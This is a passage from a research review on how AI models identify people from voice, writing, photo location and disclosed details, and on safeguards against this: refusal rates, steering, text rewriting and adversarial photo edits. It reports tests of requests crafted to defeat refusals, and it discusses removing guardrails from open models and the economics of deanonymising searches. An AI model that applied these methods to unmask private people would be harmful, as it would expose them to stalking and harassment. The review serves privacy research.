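Reuter and Jessen found a related problem in ECAPA-TDNN. Pairs of different women had an average similarity of 0.121 when both spoke English and 0.392 when both spoke Mandarin. A threshold chosen for English speakers would therefore wrongly accept many more pairs of different Mandarin speakers. The fully trained Qwen model showed a similar pattern, wrongly accepting 6% of different-speaker pairs on VoxCeleb1-O and 65% on CN-Celeb at its built-in threshold. Raising the threshold would correct a uniform shift in scores, but the higher equal error rate shows that same-speaker and different-speaker scores also overlapped more.

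Accuracy on CN-Celeb is misleading because only 1,776 of the 348,430 pairs were of the same speaker. A program that always answered "no" would be 99.49% accurate. The untrained model was 89.72% accurate but recognised only 34% of the same-speaker pairs. The fully trained model recognised 99.6% of them, but its accuracy was 34.89% because it made about 227,000 false matches alongside roughly 1,770 correct ones. With that many false matches, it would be useless for a search at that threshold.

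### Naming voices and hearing traits

Some models can name famous people from their voices. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) collected 150 clips of each of 12 public figures from videos that appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended, then removed every clip that the model could attribute from a transcript alone. When GPT-4o gave an answer for the remaining clips, it named Donald Trump correctly every time, Barack Obama 64.4% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time.

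The filter left some clues in the words. A clip about linear algebra might not be enough to identify Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, but it could help a model that had already ruled out most other candidates by voice. The test also included no private individuals, so it does not show how often the model would mistake an unknown person for a celebrity. As with faces, models are unlikely to recognise people from memory if few recordings of them are online.

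Developers' own tests do not always measure this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the released model correctly refused 98% of requests to identify someone by voice, compared with 83% for an early version. It complied with 83% of the requests it was supposed to answer, such as naming Abraham Lincoln when someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address. These figures measure whether the model answers when it should, so they do not show how well it recognises voices. He and colleagues used different instructions in their tests, and GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the time, depending on the speaker.

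Refusals also distort other results. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), GPT-4o appeared to do very badly at speaker recognition because it refused 89.5% of the questions, but it answered all the others correctly.

Models are better at identifying broad traits from a voice than at distinguishing individuals. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.5 Flash could choose which of two descriptions fitted a voice. It was right 97.4% of the time for the broadest demographic trait and 77.0% for the finest acoustic one. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models averaged 92.9% for gender but only 30.5% for age group. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at recognising accents, scored 54.1%.

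Extra training can make age estimates much more precise. In *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM*, Thebaud, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small connector between an audio model and a language model and reached an average error of 2.5 years. But the age labels were automatic estimates, so the error against people's true ages may be larger.

Several important measurements are missing. The published VoxCeleb1-O results for closed models come from GPT-4o-audio and older Gemini models, and little is known about how well the newest systems would perform with joined recordings and carefully chosen questions. Verification tests also don't measure how often a model would name the wrong person when searching thousands of private individuals, or when the speaker is missing from the gallery. Noisy phone calls need separate tests, since studio interviews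 may make the task too easy.

### When the words reveal more than the voice

Some strong models do not accept audio. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models accepted only text and images, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models did not take audio either. A user would have to give them a transcript, which leaves out pitch and accent but keeps the facts the speaker reveals.

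Suppose a woman phones a radio programme anonymously to complain about a botched restoration. She says that she builds church organs and had to close her workshop in January because of a flood. From her voice, a model might infer that she is a Scottish woman in her forties, which fits hundreds of thousands of people. If Scotland has only six female organ builders, her trade narrows the group to six. A local news report about the flood could then reveal which of them she is. The numbers in this example are invented.

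Surrounding information can also make up for poor voice recognition in meetings. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could tell who had taken on each task in simulated meetings. A system built from Gemini models was right 7% of the time with one meeting's audio and 63% of the time when it also had emails, slides and samples of the participants' voices. The researchers added these all at once, so the result does not show how much the voice samples helped.

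If no news report named the organ builder, a searcher could compare the call with recorded talks by the six women. At Qwen2.5-Omni's zero-shot error rate, the five wrong candidates would produce an average of 1.6 false matches, and the model would miss the right woman about a third of the time. At ECAPA-TDNN's error rate, they would produce an average of about 0.05 false matches, and the system would almost always recognise the right woman.

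An agent that can run code could download ECAPA-TDNN and make this comparison itself. It would do best to use the tool's score directly. When Thebaud, Wang and colleagues trained TinyLLaMA, a small language model, to judge pairs of ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, the model's error rate was 1.87%, about twice that of ECAPA-TDNN alone.

The caller could ask the radio station to distort her voice, which would make such a comparison harder, but Groningen and the flood would still appear in the transcript.

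## Refusals, rewriting and image protection

A safeguard can restore practical obscurity by making a search take more effort or succeed less often, until it is no longer worthwhile. Developers can train models to refuse or to answer vaguely, people at risk can change what they post, and platforms can limit who collects it.

### What models refuse to do

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to refuse to identify people from photos. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) reports that both models refused every plain request of this kind. On requests designed to defeat the refusal, o3 refused 95% of the time, o4-mini 88% and the older o1 77%. These models are now well out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse needlessly, but this general claim doesn't measure how often it refuses to identify people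 from photos.

Refusals to locate photos seem to depend on how the user asks. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that o3 named the right city for 46.9% of photos with one method of questioning and 38.1% with another, largely because it refused more often with the second.

Models rarely refuse requests to name a text's author. Of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for under 2% of texts. Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of texts, counting answers such as "anonymous", but it usually cited a lack of evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and anonymous answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

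Those figures come from Anthropic's programming interface (API). Through Claude Code, the company's coding program, the same model gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. Desai and colleagues then compared the two routes on 500 of the comments, using two wordings of the request.

| Request | Route | Comments with a name given | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
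| Wording A | API | 480 | 181 |
| Wording A | Claude Code | 291 | 145 |
| Wording B | API | 296 | 157 |
| Wording B | Claude Code | 34 | 22 |

With wording A, Claude Code's extra refusals removed about half the wrong names but only a fifth of the correct ones, so they mainly protected people the model would have wrongly named. With wording B, they removed 86% of the correct names as well. The researchers had switched off Claude Code's tools and replaced its standard instructions with their own, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The difference does show that a developer could make a current model far more reluctant to name authors. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

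### Requests that look harmless

The purpose of asking "Who is this?" about a photo of a stranger is fairly plain, but many other requests look like ordinary work. A recruiter asks for a summary of a candidate's public posts, a historian asks who probably wrote an unsigned pamphlet, and a man asks where his grandmother's wedding photo was taken. A stalker might make any of these requests in the same words. Linking accounts also consists largely of summarising, searching and comparing, which people routinely ask models to do.

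Suppose one such request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 malicious and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its refusals would be mistakes. These rates are invented, but developers do face this problem. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, o3 failed to comply with about 16% of harmless requests on safety-related topics.

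The right answer can also depend on facts outside the request. The stories and journal reviews that Desai and colleagues collected were publicly signed, so refusing to name their authors would have protected nobody. The ICML reviews were confidential. If a model receives only the text of a review, that text doesn't reliably show whether the review was publicly signed or confidential.

### Giving a less precise location

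When asked where a photo was taken, a model can answer vaguely instead of refusing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this with four small open models in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. They used 1,198 photos that people had labelled with the most precise location a model should reveal: the exact place, a country or city, or nothing as specific as a country. A public landmark might get the most precise label and a private home the least precise.

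Their method reads and adjusts the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, without retraining the model. The researchers took the state just before the model starts to answer, averaged it for each of the three labels, and found a direction along which the averages lined up in order. A new photo's position along this direction determines how precise the answer should be. While the model writes, the method adds a fixed set of numbers to its internal state to push the answer towards less or more detail. If a country or city is appropriate, the method adds nothing.

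| Model | Right precision: before | After | Too precise: before | After | Too vague: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 54.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7% | 54.3% | 40.7% | 28.0% | 20.6% | 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 40.8% | 27.1% |

The adjusted models did better than a model that never revealed even the country, which would have been right for 98 of the 243 test photos (40%). But they still revealed too much for 17% to 31% of photos. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level of detail for every photo, Qwen3.5-4B revealed too much 25.7% of the time, so choosing the right level was only part of the difficulty. Ordinary fine-tuning cut that figure to 13.2% but more than doubled how often the model's answers were too vague.

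The method did worse on photos from Luo and colleagues' Californian collection, where the adjusted models gave locations at the right level of precision for 30% to 44% of photos. Always withholding the country would have been right for 64% of them, because most showed private spaces. The method also protects people only if whoever runs the model applies it.

### Rewriting a text

Writers can protect themselves without waiting for a developer to act. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content and meaning. It rewrote each text twice, and the table gives the average share of authors that two models could still name.

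| Texts | Opus 5.5: original | Rewritten | Argon: original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting replaces punctuation, spelling habits and turns of phrase but leaves the subject, the argument, the works cited and any knowledge the writer shares with few others. This would explain why papers gained so little protection, since their methods and references can point to an author however the text is worded. Private reviews gained the most, but only six people wrote them, so the size of that gain may not apply to other reviewers. Well-known writers gained little. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated very familiar,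 and still identified the writer of 27.5 on average after rewriting.

The researchers did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts. If rewriting lowered its accuracy on Reddit comments by the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, it would still correctly attribute about 19% of them, more than Opus 5.5 did with the originals. The move from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, less than two months later, would then have cancelled the benefit of rewriting.

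Against a search based on personal details, changing the prose does almost nothing. The web agent that Lermen and colleagues tested saw only a model's summaries of people's posts and still named most of the people. A writer worried about this kind of search has to remove facts, and automatic tools for doing so are unreliable. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, proposed a test that takes two documents about the same person and compares the cleaned version of one with both versions of the other:

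leak = max(0, D(x′, y′) − D(x′, y))

Here x′ and y′ are the cleaned documents, y is the second document before cleaning, and D is the distance in meaning according to an embedding model. If x′ is closer to y than to y′, the leak is above zero, and x′ probably still contains something associated with the person.

The researchers tested 34 ways of cleaning images, 16 models on social media posts and four off-the-shelf tools for removing personal details from emails. Every group of tests showed leaks. The emails were 1,841 messages from the energy company Enron that mentioned Ken Lay, its former chairman. For three of the tools, the worst leak involved an email that still contained Lay's name, while for the fourth, the name was gone but other identifying facts remained. A leak shows an association, which may be too weak for a stranger to identify anyone. The score for a whole collection comes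 from its worst pair.

### AI-written text as cover

Models rarely named the reviewer when a review appeared to be AI-written. The detector Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 signed journal reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for 1% to 4% of these. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of reviews labelled AI-generated, 23.8% of those labelled mixed and 45.4% of those labelled human. For papers, its figures were 13%, 41% and 85%, though the AI group had only 30 papers.

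AI prose probably explains only part of this gap. Having a model rewrite the journal reviews lowered accuracy by about a third, whereas Fable 5.2's accuracy was more than 90% lower on AI-labelled reviews than on human ones. In many of the AI-labelled reviews, a model may have supplied the opinions as well as the wording, leaving little that could identify the reviewer. People who have AI write their reviews may also be less familiar to the models. The study did not separate these explanations.

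If the first is right, AI gives good cover to people who have little of their own to say. It would give much less to a nurse reporting a series of medication errors on her ward, because her report has to describe the errors. Readers who notice AI prose may take a genuine complaint less seriously, and Fable 5.2 recognised it in 81% of texts in which a model had written or reworked a person's ideas. The nurse would also have given the company running the chatbot her account of the errors, possibly under her own name.

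Widespread AI writing could still create some new obscurity over time. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. People who use a model for everything they publish from now on will leave few samples of their own prose for later models to learn from, unless they already have something like ten years of forum posts online.

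### Altering a photo

Adversarial perturbation changes many pixels slightly so that a model misreads the photo. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, state the aim as finding the change δ that will

maximise distance(f(I + δ), G), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where I is the photo, G is its true location and f is the model's guess. Colour values run from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues consider a limit of 16 too visible, although earlier methods often needed that much.

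Nobody outside the company can calculate the best δ for a commercial model, so designers calculate it for open image models and hope it also works on the commercial one. Earlier methods made a photo's embedding resemble that of a picture taken somewhere else, which could also lead a model to describe things that weren't there. They typically worked on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the effect weakened when they enlarged δ to fit a normal photo. GeoShield instead has a model write a description of the scene that leaves out clues to its location. GeoShield then subtracts the embedding of this description from that of the photo, treats what is left as the location signal, and tries to suppress it. It also works on patches of the full-size photo and on objects that could reveal the location, such as towers.

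*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes its changes with a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step. The method uses GeoCLIP to guide changes to the compressed version of the photo during these steps, so they affect what the scene suggests about its location more than they affect individual pixels. Five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then placed fewer than 5% of photos within 1 km. This is a small improvement for street views, since Gemini 3.8 Flash placed only 7% of those within 1 km without protection, but a large one for photos full of shop signs. The method can also repaint visible clues to hide the region or country. With repainting, the models named the right country for 20% of photos and never the right region.

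GeoCloak starts with visible clues, because small details at the edge of a photo often give away its location. In one example, a little floor sign in Khmer script showed that the photo came from Cambodia. The system works in rounds:

1. A model lists the clues and scores how precisely each one reveals the location.
2. The system picks a clue with a high score for its size, then erases it, replaces it with something from a neighbouring country, or adds a misleading object nearby. It can also use adversarial perturbation for clues that are too large to edit.
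3. It undoes the change if the main subject is different or the photo no longer looks enough like the original.
4. The model tries to locate the photo again, and the process stops when it fails or after 20 rounds.

Wu and colleagues compared GeoCloak with GeoShield and M-Attack, one of the earlier perturbation methods. They left out photos dominated by famous landmarks because people who post those probably don't mind revealing where they were.

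| Measure | No protection | M-Attack | GeoShield | GeoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city, average over 11 ways of locating photos | 41.2% | 24.5% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| Right city, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 13.8% |
| Right city, GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 21.5% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Image quality, out of 5 | – | 2.63 | 2.53 | 4.43 |

The quality scores come from two people who rated 100 photos without knowing which method had altered them. The scores conflict with the claim by GeoShield's researchers that its changes are imperceptible. Wu and colleagues also report that GeoCloak's photos stayed much closer to the originals in CLIP's embedding space (a similarity of 0.92, against 0.42 for GeoShield). This comparison is unfair because GeoShield is designed to push photos away from their original embeddings, while GeoCloak rejects edits that bring the similarity below 0.85.

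GeoCloak's protection carried over to models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which guided the edits. Wu and colleagues did not test Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2, though, and a posted photo has to withstand every model that comes out while it is online. Editing should last better than perturbation, because a later model may be able to ignore altered pixels but can't read a sign that has been removed. Editing was also more effective in the tests. On one collection, edits alone reduced accuracy from 24.1% to 5.1%, while perturbation alone reduced it to 15.4% under the same limit on visible damage.

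A searcher who suspected editing named the right city for 15.9% of the protected photos, compared with 11.1% for one who didn't. Posting several photos also weakens the protection. If each edited photo had an independent 9.9% chance of revealing the right city, at least one photo in a set of ten would reveal it about 65% of the time.

Protecting a photo costs more than the search it is meant to prevent. GeoCloak took a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo, so an album of 500 would take almost three days of computing and $160. The user must also give the system the photo's true location, which reveals it to any outside company whose models the system calls. A version built from open models avoids sharing the location with outside companies but protects slightly less well (7.4% instead of 4.0% on the same collection). The edits also make the photo inaccurate. A false street sign may not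 matter in a picture of a birthday lunch, but it would ruin a photo meant as evidence.

### Scraping, search and deletion

Platforms can slow down anyone who wants to copy many profiles. If a forum limited each visitor to 1,000 profiles a day, one visitor would need about three months to collect the 89,000 in the largest test by Lermen and colleagues, and nearly three years to collect a million. An organisation using many accounts could go faster, but it would have to pay for them and risk detection. The limit would hardly affect a stalker who wants to read one person's posts, or someone who pastes a single comment into a model that can already identify its author.

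Keeping pages out of search engines may protect individuals better, since finding the right page was the hardest step for Wen and Li's agents. Platforms could hide old profiles from search by default and still let members read them. This would restore one of the obstacles that Hartzog and Stutzman listed, but it would also make it harder for strangers to find people who want to be found.

Websites can also ask AI companies not to collect their pages, usually through a file called robots.txt. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* that it applies such opt-outs where they are available and filters its training data to reduce personal information. Only the website can opt out, so a forum user who wants their posts excluded has to persuade the forum's owner. The opt-out also doesn't cover copies of a post on other sites. Filtering out phone numbers and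 addresses would still leave the prose and opinions that identify a writer.

Deleting a post removes it from the forum and eventually from search results, but it does not change a model already trained on the post. Training makes small adjustments to billions of numbers, so the model has no separate entry for the post that someone could erase. The developer could block the person's name in answers or train a new model without the person's writing, though retraining would be far too expensive for one request. Neither step would change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Deletion can keep a post out of later models if nobody has already copied it into a training collection.

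## What can be forecast for each kind of clue

The argument that practical obscurity will keep eroding assumes that new models identify people more accurately, that each attempt gets cheaper, that searchers can get the reference data they need, and that safeguards do not push the cost back up. A search is worthwhile when qV > C. Better accuracy and better data raise q, falling prices lower C, and weak safeguards let C stay low.

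Some premises matter more than others. If each attempt cost a tenth as much and accuracy stayed the same, a searcher could break even on a name worth a tenth as much. But without reference data, a searcher has nothing to match the clue against, no matter how good or cheap the model is.

### Accuracy across model releases

Writing has the best evidence of improvement. On Reddit comments, Desai and colleagues measured 16.8% for Opus 5.5 and 31.1% for Fable 5.2, which came out less than two months later. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting in that comparison, but it still led when both models ran at medium effort. It scored 68.9% against 55.5% on comments from accounts that each model rated as at least slightly familiar. The models' ratings differed, so the two figures cover somewhat different accounts. Fable and Opus are also separate product lines, so release date may explain only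 part of the gap.

A new release can also bring almost no improvement. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came out about a month after Gemini 4 Argon. At the same effort setting, Carbon identified who wrote 12.0% of Reddit comments and 40.3% of the private reviews, compared with 10.0% and 40.7% for Argon.

Across 61 models in the same paper, accuracy at telling AI-written text and ideas from human ones correlates at 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. That correlation doesn't carry over to naming people, so the index can't be relied on to forecast that ability. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol detect AI prose about equally well (93.3% and 93.4%), yet Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 48.8% of the ICML reviews and Sol for 22.3%. Recognizing individual writers evidently depends on something besides general capability, most likely on whose writing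 the developer trained on.

For the other clues, researchers have mostly measured a single date:

- **Disclosed details.** Lermen and colleagues used one generation of models. More reasoning improved their results, which hints that better models would too.
- **Photo location.** Jiang and colleagues ran their photographer-separated test once, in 2026. Earlier tests used other photos, and in one of them GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model.
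- **Faces.** Scores for open models have risen, but the test designs changed along with the models. The strongest commercial models have no published scores on private people's faces.
- **Voice.** On the standard list of celebrity recordings, Gemini 3 Flash made twice as many errors as the older GPT-4o-audio.
- **Gait.** No published zero-shot test of identification by gait alone seems to exist, so there isn't even a first point on the curve.
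- **Metadata.** A parser already reads coordinates exactly, which leaves no accuracy to gain.

General capability has kept rising. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on the Epoch index in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 a year later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Better visual reasoning should help a model locate photos and compare faces, but nobody has measured by how much.

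### The price of an attempt

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper vary widely, partly because they measure different things. An older Epoch AI estimate was that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI doubted that they would last. A later Epoch AI piece, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, uses a figure of 5- to 10-fold a year. It warns that even this decline may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents and may look better on benchmarks than they are in use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer to mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

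Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices per token (a word or part of one) halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but show hardly any trend for flagship models. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Someone content with today's accuracy will therefore pay far less next year, but someone who insists on the newest model may pay as much as they do now.

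Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person. If prices fell 3.2-fold a year, the slowest of these rates for fixed performance, the same work would cost between 10 and 40 cents per person after two years. It could cost more, because web search fees may not fall as quickly. At the 3.4% success rate from the interviews with ordinary workers, a fall from $4 to 40 cents would cut the break-even value of a name from about $118 to about $12, even if accuracy did not improve.

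Further price falls will make little difference for several clues. Identifying a text's author already costs only a few cents, and reading metadata costs practically nothing. Specialised face and voice systems need so little computing per comparison that a language model can't realistically be cheaper. At the speed measured for faces, a general-purpose model would need more than five years of processor time to compare one person with a million others. Even if that cost fell fivefold every year, the same search at the end of 2029 would still cost as much as two weeks of the processor's time does now.

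### Reference data

The clues differ most on this premise. For writing, the reference data are what the model learned in training, so they exist almost only for prolific authors. For disclosed details, the reference data are web pages about the person. Scientists and software engineers usually have such pages, but many of the workers who gave those interviews apparently did not.

Zero-shot photo location, which needs no collection of reference photos, works well enough to identify a city. But finding one house among thousands of similar ones usually requires street-level imagery of that street.

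Photo metadata can give a searcher the location directly, but only if the searcher can get the original file. A few coordinates can also identify a person. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points would single out 93% of people in a location dataset of 60 million. Their guaranteed minimum was 22% with four points and 87% with five. Four geotagged holiday photos would supply four points, but only someone with location records for a whole population, such as a phone company or data broker, could do the matching.

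Face search engines have already collected photos of faces, but a searcher may have to gather named voice recordings one by one. For gait, a stranger mostly can't get reference footage of private people, and a better model won't supply it.

### When safeguards stop binding

A developer can make its own model refuse to identify people, but this protects them only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Users can remove an open model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

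Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April, a level the closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November. The lag was about seven months in the furniture test and six to seven months in hacking skills, though the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The figure for private benchmarks is probably the better guide here, because developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen.

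With a lag of four to ten months, an open model would match Fable 5.2 (released in November 2026) between March and September 2027. Matching it at identifying people from their writing may take longer, because a lag measured on reasoning tests may not apply to remembering obscure people. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model that Desai and colleagues asked to name people, did so for 5.4% of the ICML reviews. However, it is a weak representative of open models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it comfortably at detecting AI prose.

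Safeguards now do little to prevent identification from disclosed details, because two of the five best agents in Wen and Li's tests ran on open weights. A chatbot's refusal also doesn't protect anyone from a metadata parser or a voice matcher such as ECAPA-TDNN, which is free to download. Refusals may cause the longest delay for photo location, if the seven-month lag in visual reasoning applies to it.

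### From a small test to a large population

Finding someone among 100 people is easier than among a million, and most tests use small pools. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, show how to estimate the difference. Their measure is correctness, κ, the share of people in a pool whom a technique correctly identifies.

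Imagine sorting *n* people into groups that the technique can't tell apart. In a group of four, it can only guess, and it is right a quarter of the time. On average, it gets one person right per group, whatever the group's size, so

κ(*n*) = number of groups / *n*

As the pool grows, more newcomers fall into existing groups, and κ drops. How fast it drops depends on the clue's entropy, which is the average amount of information it carries, and its tail complexity, which is high when many people have profiles that hardly anyone shares. Measuring κ at two or more pool sizes is enough to estimate both and to predict κ for a larger pool.

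In the researchers' own example, a technique identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. Their method predicts about 21% for 10,000. A simplified version with *M* equally common profiles shows where the collapse comes from:

κ(*n*) = (*M* / *n*) × [1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ]

With *M* = 2,150, this gives 98%, 80% and 21% for the three pools. A pool of 10,000 people has at most 2,150 distinct profiles, so the technique can identify at most 2,150 of them correctly. A straight line through the two measurements, falling 19 points for each tenfold increase in pool size, would have predicted 61% for that pool.

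Lermen and colleagues drew that kind of line to estimate 45% recall at 90% precision among a million accounts. Rocher and colleagues found that such lines can be badly wrong in either direction. Measured recall declined gently, from 68.3% at 1,000 accounts to 55.2% at 89,000, which looks more like a clue with many rare profiles than like the example above. Recall at 90% precision is also a different measure from κ. The 45% estimate may well be about right, but recall could still start to drop sharply beyond the largest pool tested.

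The scaling method's own error grows as it extrapolates further. For techniques based on machine learning, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 10 percentage points when the full population was ten times the largest pool measured, 18 points at a hundred times and 23 points at a thousand times, where picking values at random gave an error of 29 points. This weakens the paper's most striking prediction, which extrapolates by a factor of more than 7,000. The prediction is that a Google face-recognition system tested on a million faces would correctly pick out 62% of the world's 7.53 billion people from a single photo.

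The method can still show how little we can infer from a small test. GPT-4.1 picked the right person out of four in 92.3% of ordinary photos. If there were only 19 equally common appearances, a model with that score would find the right person among 1,000 about 2% of the time. If there were a long tail of rare appearances, the same formula gives about 62%. A score from one pool size isn't enough to tell which case holds, so a forecast for a camera network shouldn't use the 92.3%.

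A scaling law also describes a fixed technique. Rocher and colleagues concluded in January 2025, from a test on 500 authors, that finding a comment's author among all of a country's internet users might work only for a few outliers. Less than two years later, Fable 5.2 named the writer of over half of the ICML reviewers' texts without a list of candidates. The model was unusually familiar with those reviewers, so the earlier conclusion may still hold for the general public. But it used a different source of information from the 2025 system, rather than the same technique on a larger scale.

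### Reasons to expect less

The people in these tests are easier to find than most. Many of the people Lermen and colleagues studied had linked their own accounts, and Fable 5.2's Reddit score falls from 31% to 24% when each person counts equally, rather than each comment.

Rare matches are a harder obstacle to overcome, because higher recall barely helps. Suppose one target in 1,000 is in the pool, and a system names someone for 1% of those who aren't. If it correctly identifies 50% of the people who are in the pool and misidentifies 2%, about 5% of its answers are right. Raising the 50% to 80%, a large advance, would increase the share of right answers to only 7%. The rate of false names for people outside the pool has to fall, but hardly any study has tracked that rate from one model to the next. Rocher's κ doesn't measure it either, since everyone sought is in the gallery.

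People also change what they post. About half the signed journal reviews in the study by Desai and colleagues appeared to be AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named few of those reviewers. If that share rose to 80% and the model's accuracy on each kind of review stayed the same, its overall accuracy would fall from 21% to about 11%. So a forecast of rising accuracy could be wrong even if no model got worse. However, posts that are already public would remain as identifying as before.

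The problems these objections raise make a search less likely to succeed, but not more expensive. They hinder a searcher who needs to be right, such as an employer about to dismiss someone, much more than a harasser who can tolerate 30 wrong guesses.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2029

Lermen and colleagues wrote that, without mitigations, future models would put their attack within reach of practically any adversary. Desai and colleagues expect the risk to grow as models improve. Neither group gave a date or a probability.

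The forecasts below are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and no formula produced the probabilities. "Zero-shot" here also means without tools or web access. Each deadline is 31 December. A forecast that depends on a particular test lapses if nobody publishes such a test in time. A forecast that no model will do something stands until somebody publishes a counterexample.

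| Clue | Deadline | Forecast | Probability | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2027 | A zero-shot model names the author of at least 40% of new Reddit comments chosen as Desai and colleagues chose theirs | 70% | A best score below 40% |
| Writing | 2027 | An open-weight model reaches 31% on the same kind of sample | 50% | A best open-weight score below 31% |
| Writing | 2029 | No zero-shot model exceeds 15% on comments by people who had not posted in that forum for a year | 75% | Any score above 15% |
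| Disclosed details | 2027 | A web agent names at least 60% of people like the 338 Hacker News users, at 90% precision, for 50 cents or less each | 80% | Lower recall or precision, or a higher cost, in the best test |
| Disclosed details | 2029 | An agent names at least 10% of ordinary workers from interviews, at 90% precision, checked against their real names | 55% | A best result below 10%, or lower precision |
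| Photo location | 2027 | A zero-shot model places at least 30% of the 4,536 Flickr photos within 1 km | 70% | A best score below 30% |
| Photo location | 2029 | No zero-shot model places 20% of them within 100 m | 75% | Any score of 20% or more |
| Metadata | 2027 | Given folders of original phone photos with coordinates, a general-purpose agent finds the owner's home to within 100 m for at least 90% of volunteers | 85% | A best score below 90% |
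| Metadata | 2029 | Facebook still removes coordinates from the public copies of uploaded photos | 90% | A downloaded copy that retains them |
| Faces | 2027 | On cropped faces of private people, a specialised network misses fewer genuine pairs than any zero-shot model at one false match per 10,000 | 90% | A zero-shot model that misses as few or fewer |
| Faces | 2029 | An agent with a public face search engine names at least half of a group of volunteers who aren't public figures | 50% | A best result below half |
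| Gait | 2027 | No zero-shot model ranks the right person first in half of searches on the silhouettes in Gait3D | 95% | Any score of 50% or more |
| Gait | 2029 | The same | 85% | The same |
| Voice | 2027 | A zero-shot model's equal error rate on VoxCeleb1-O falls below 10% | 50% | A best rate of 10% or more |
| Voice | 2029 | The best specialised system still makes at most half as many errors there as any zero-shot model | 75% | A zero-shot model with less than twice its error rate |

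The 40% threshold for writing is harder to reach than it looks. Users with more than 200 posts in a forum wrote 388 of the 1,258 comments. A model that named all of those users, and did no better than Fable 5.2 on everyone else, would score 43%. Further gains would have to come from people who write less. Fable 5.2 named 2% of commenters with no recent posts in the forum, and the 15% limit for 2029 is higher because some of them may have written a lot elsewhere. The open-weight forecast has even odds because the usual lag points to 2027, but DeepSeek scored only 5.3% on Reddit.

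For disclosed details, the 2027 forecast assumes no gain in accuracy, since the agent already named 67% at the required precision. It only requires the cost to fall from a few dollars to 50 cents. The 2029 forecast is much less certain. A stronger model should beat the 3.4% that Wen and Li reached with a small model, but it will still fail when the page it needs doesn't exist.

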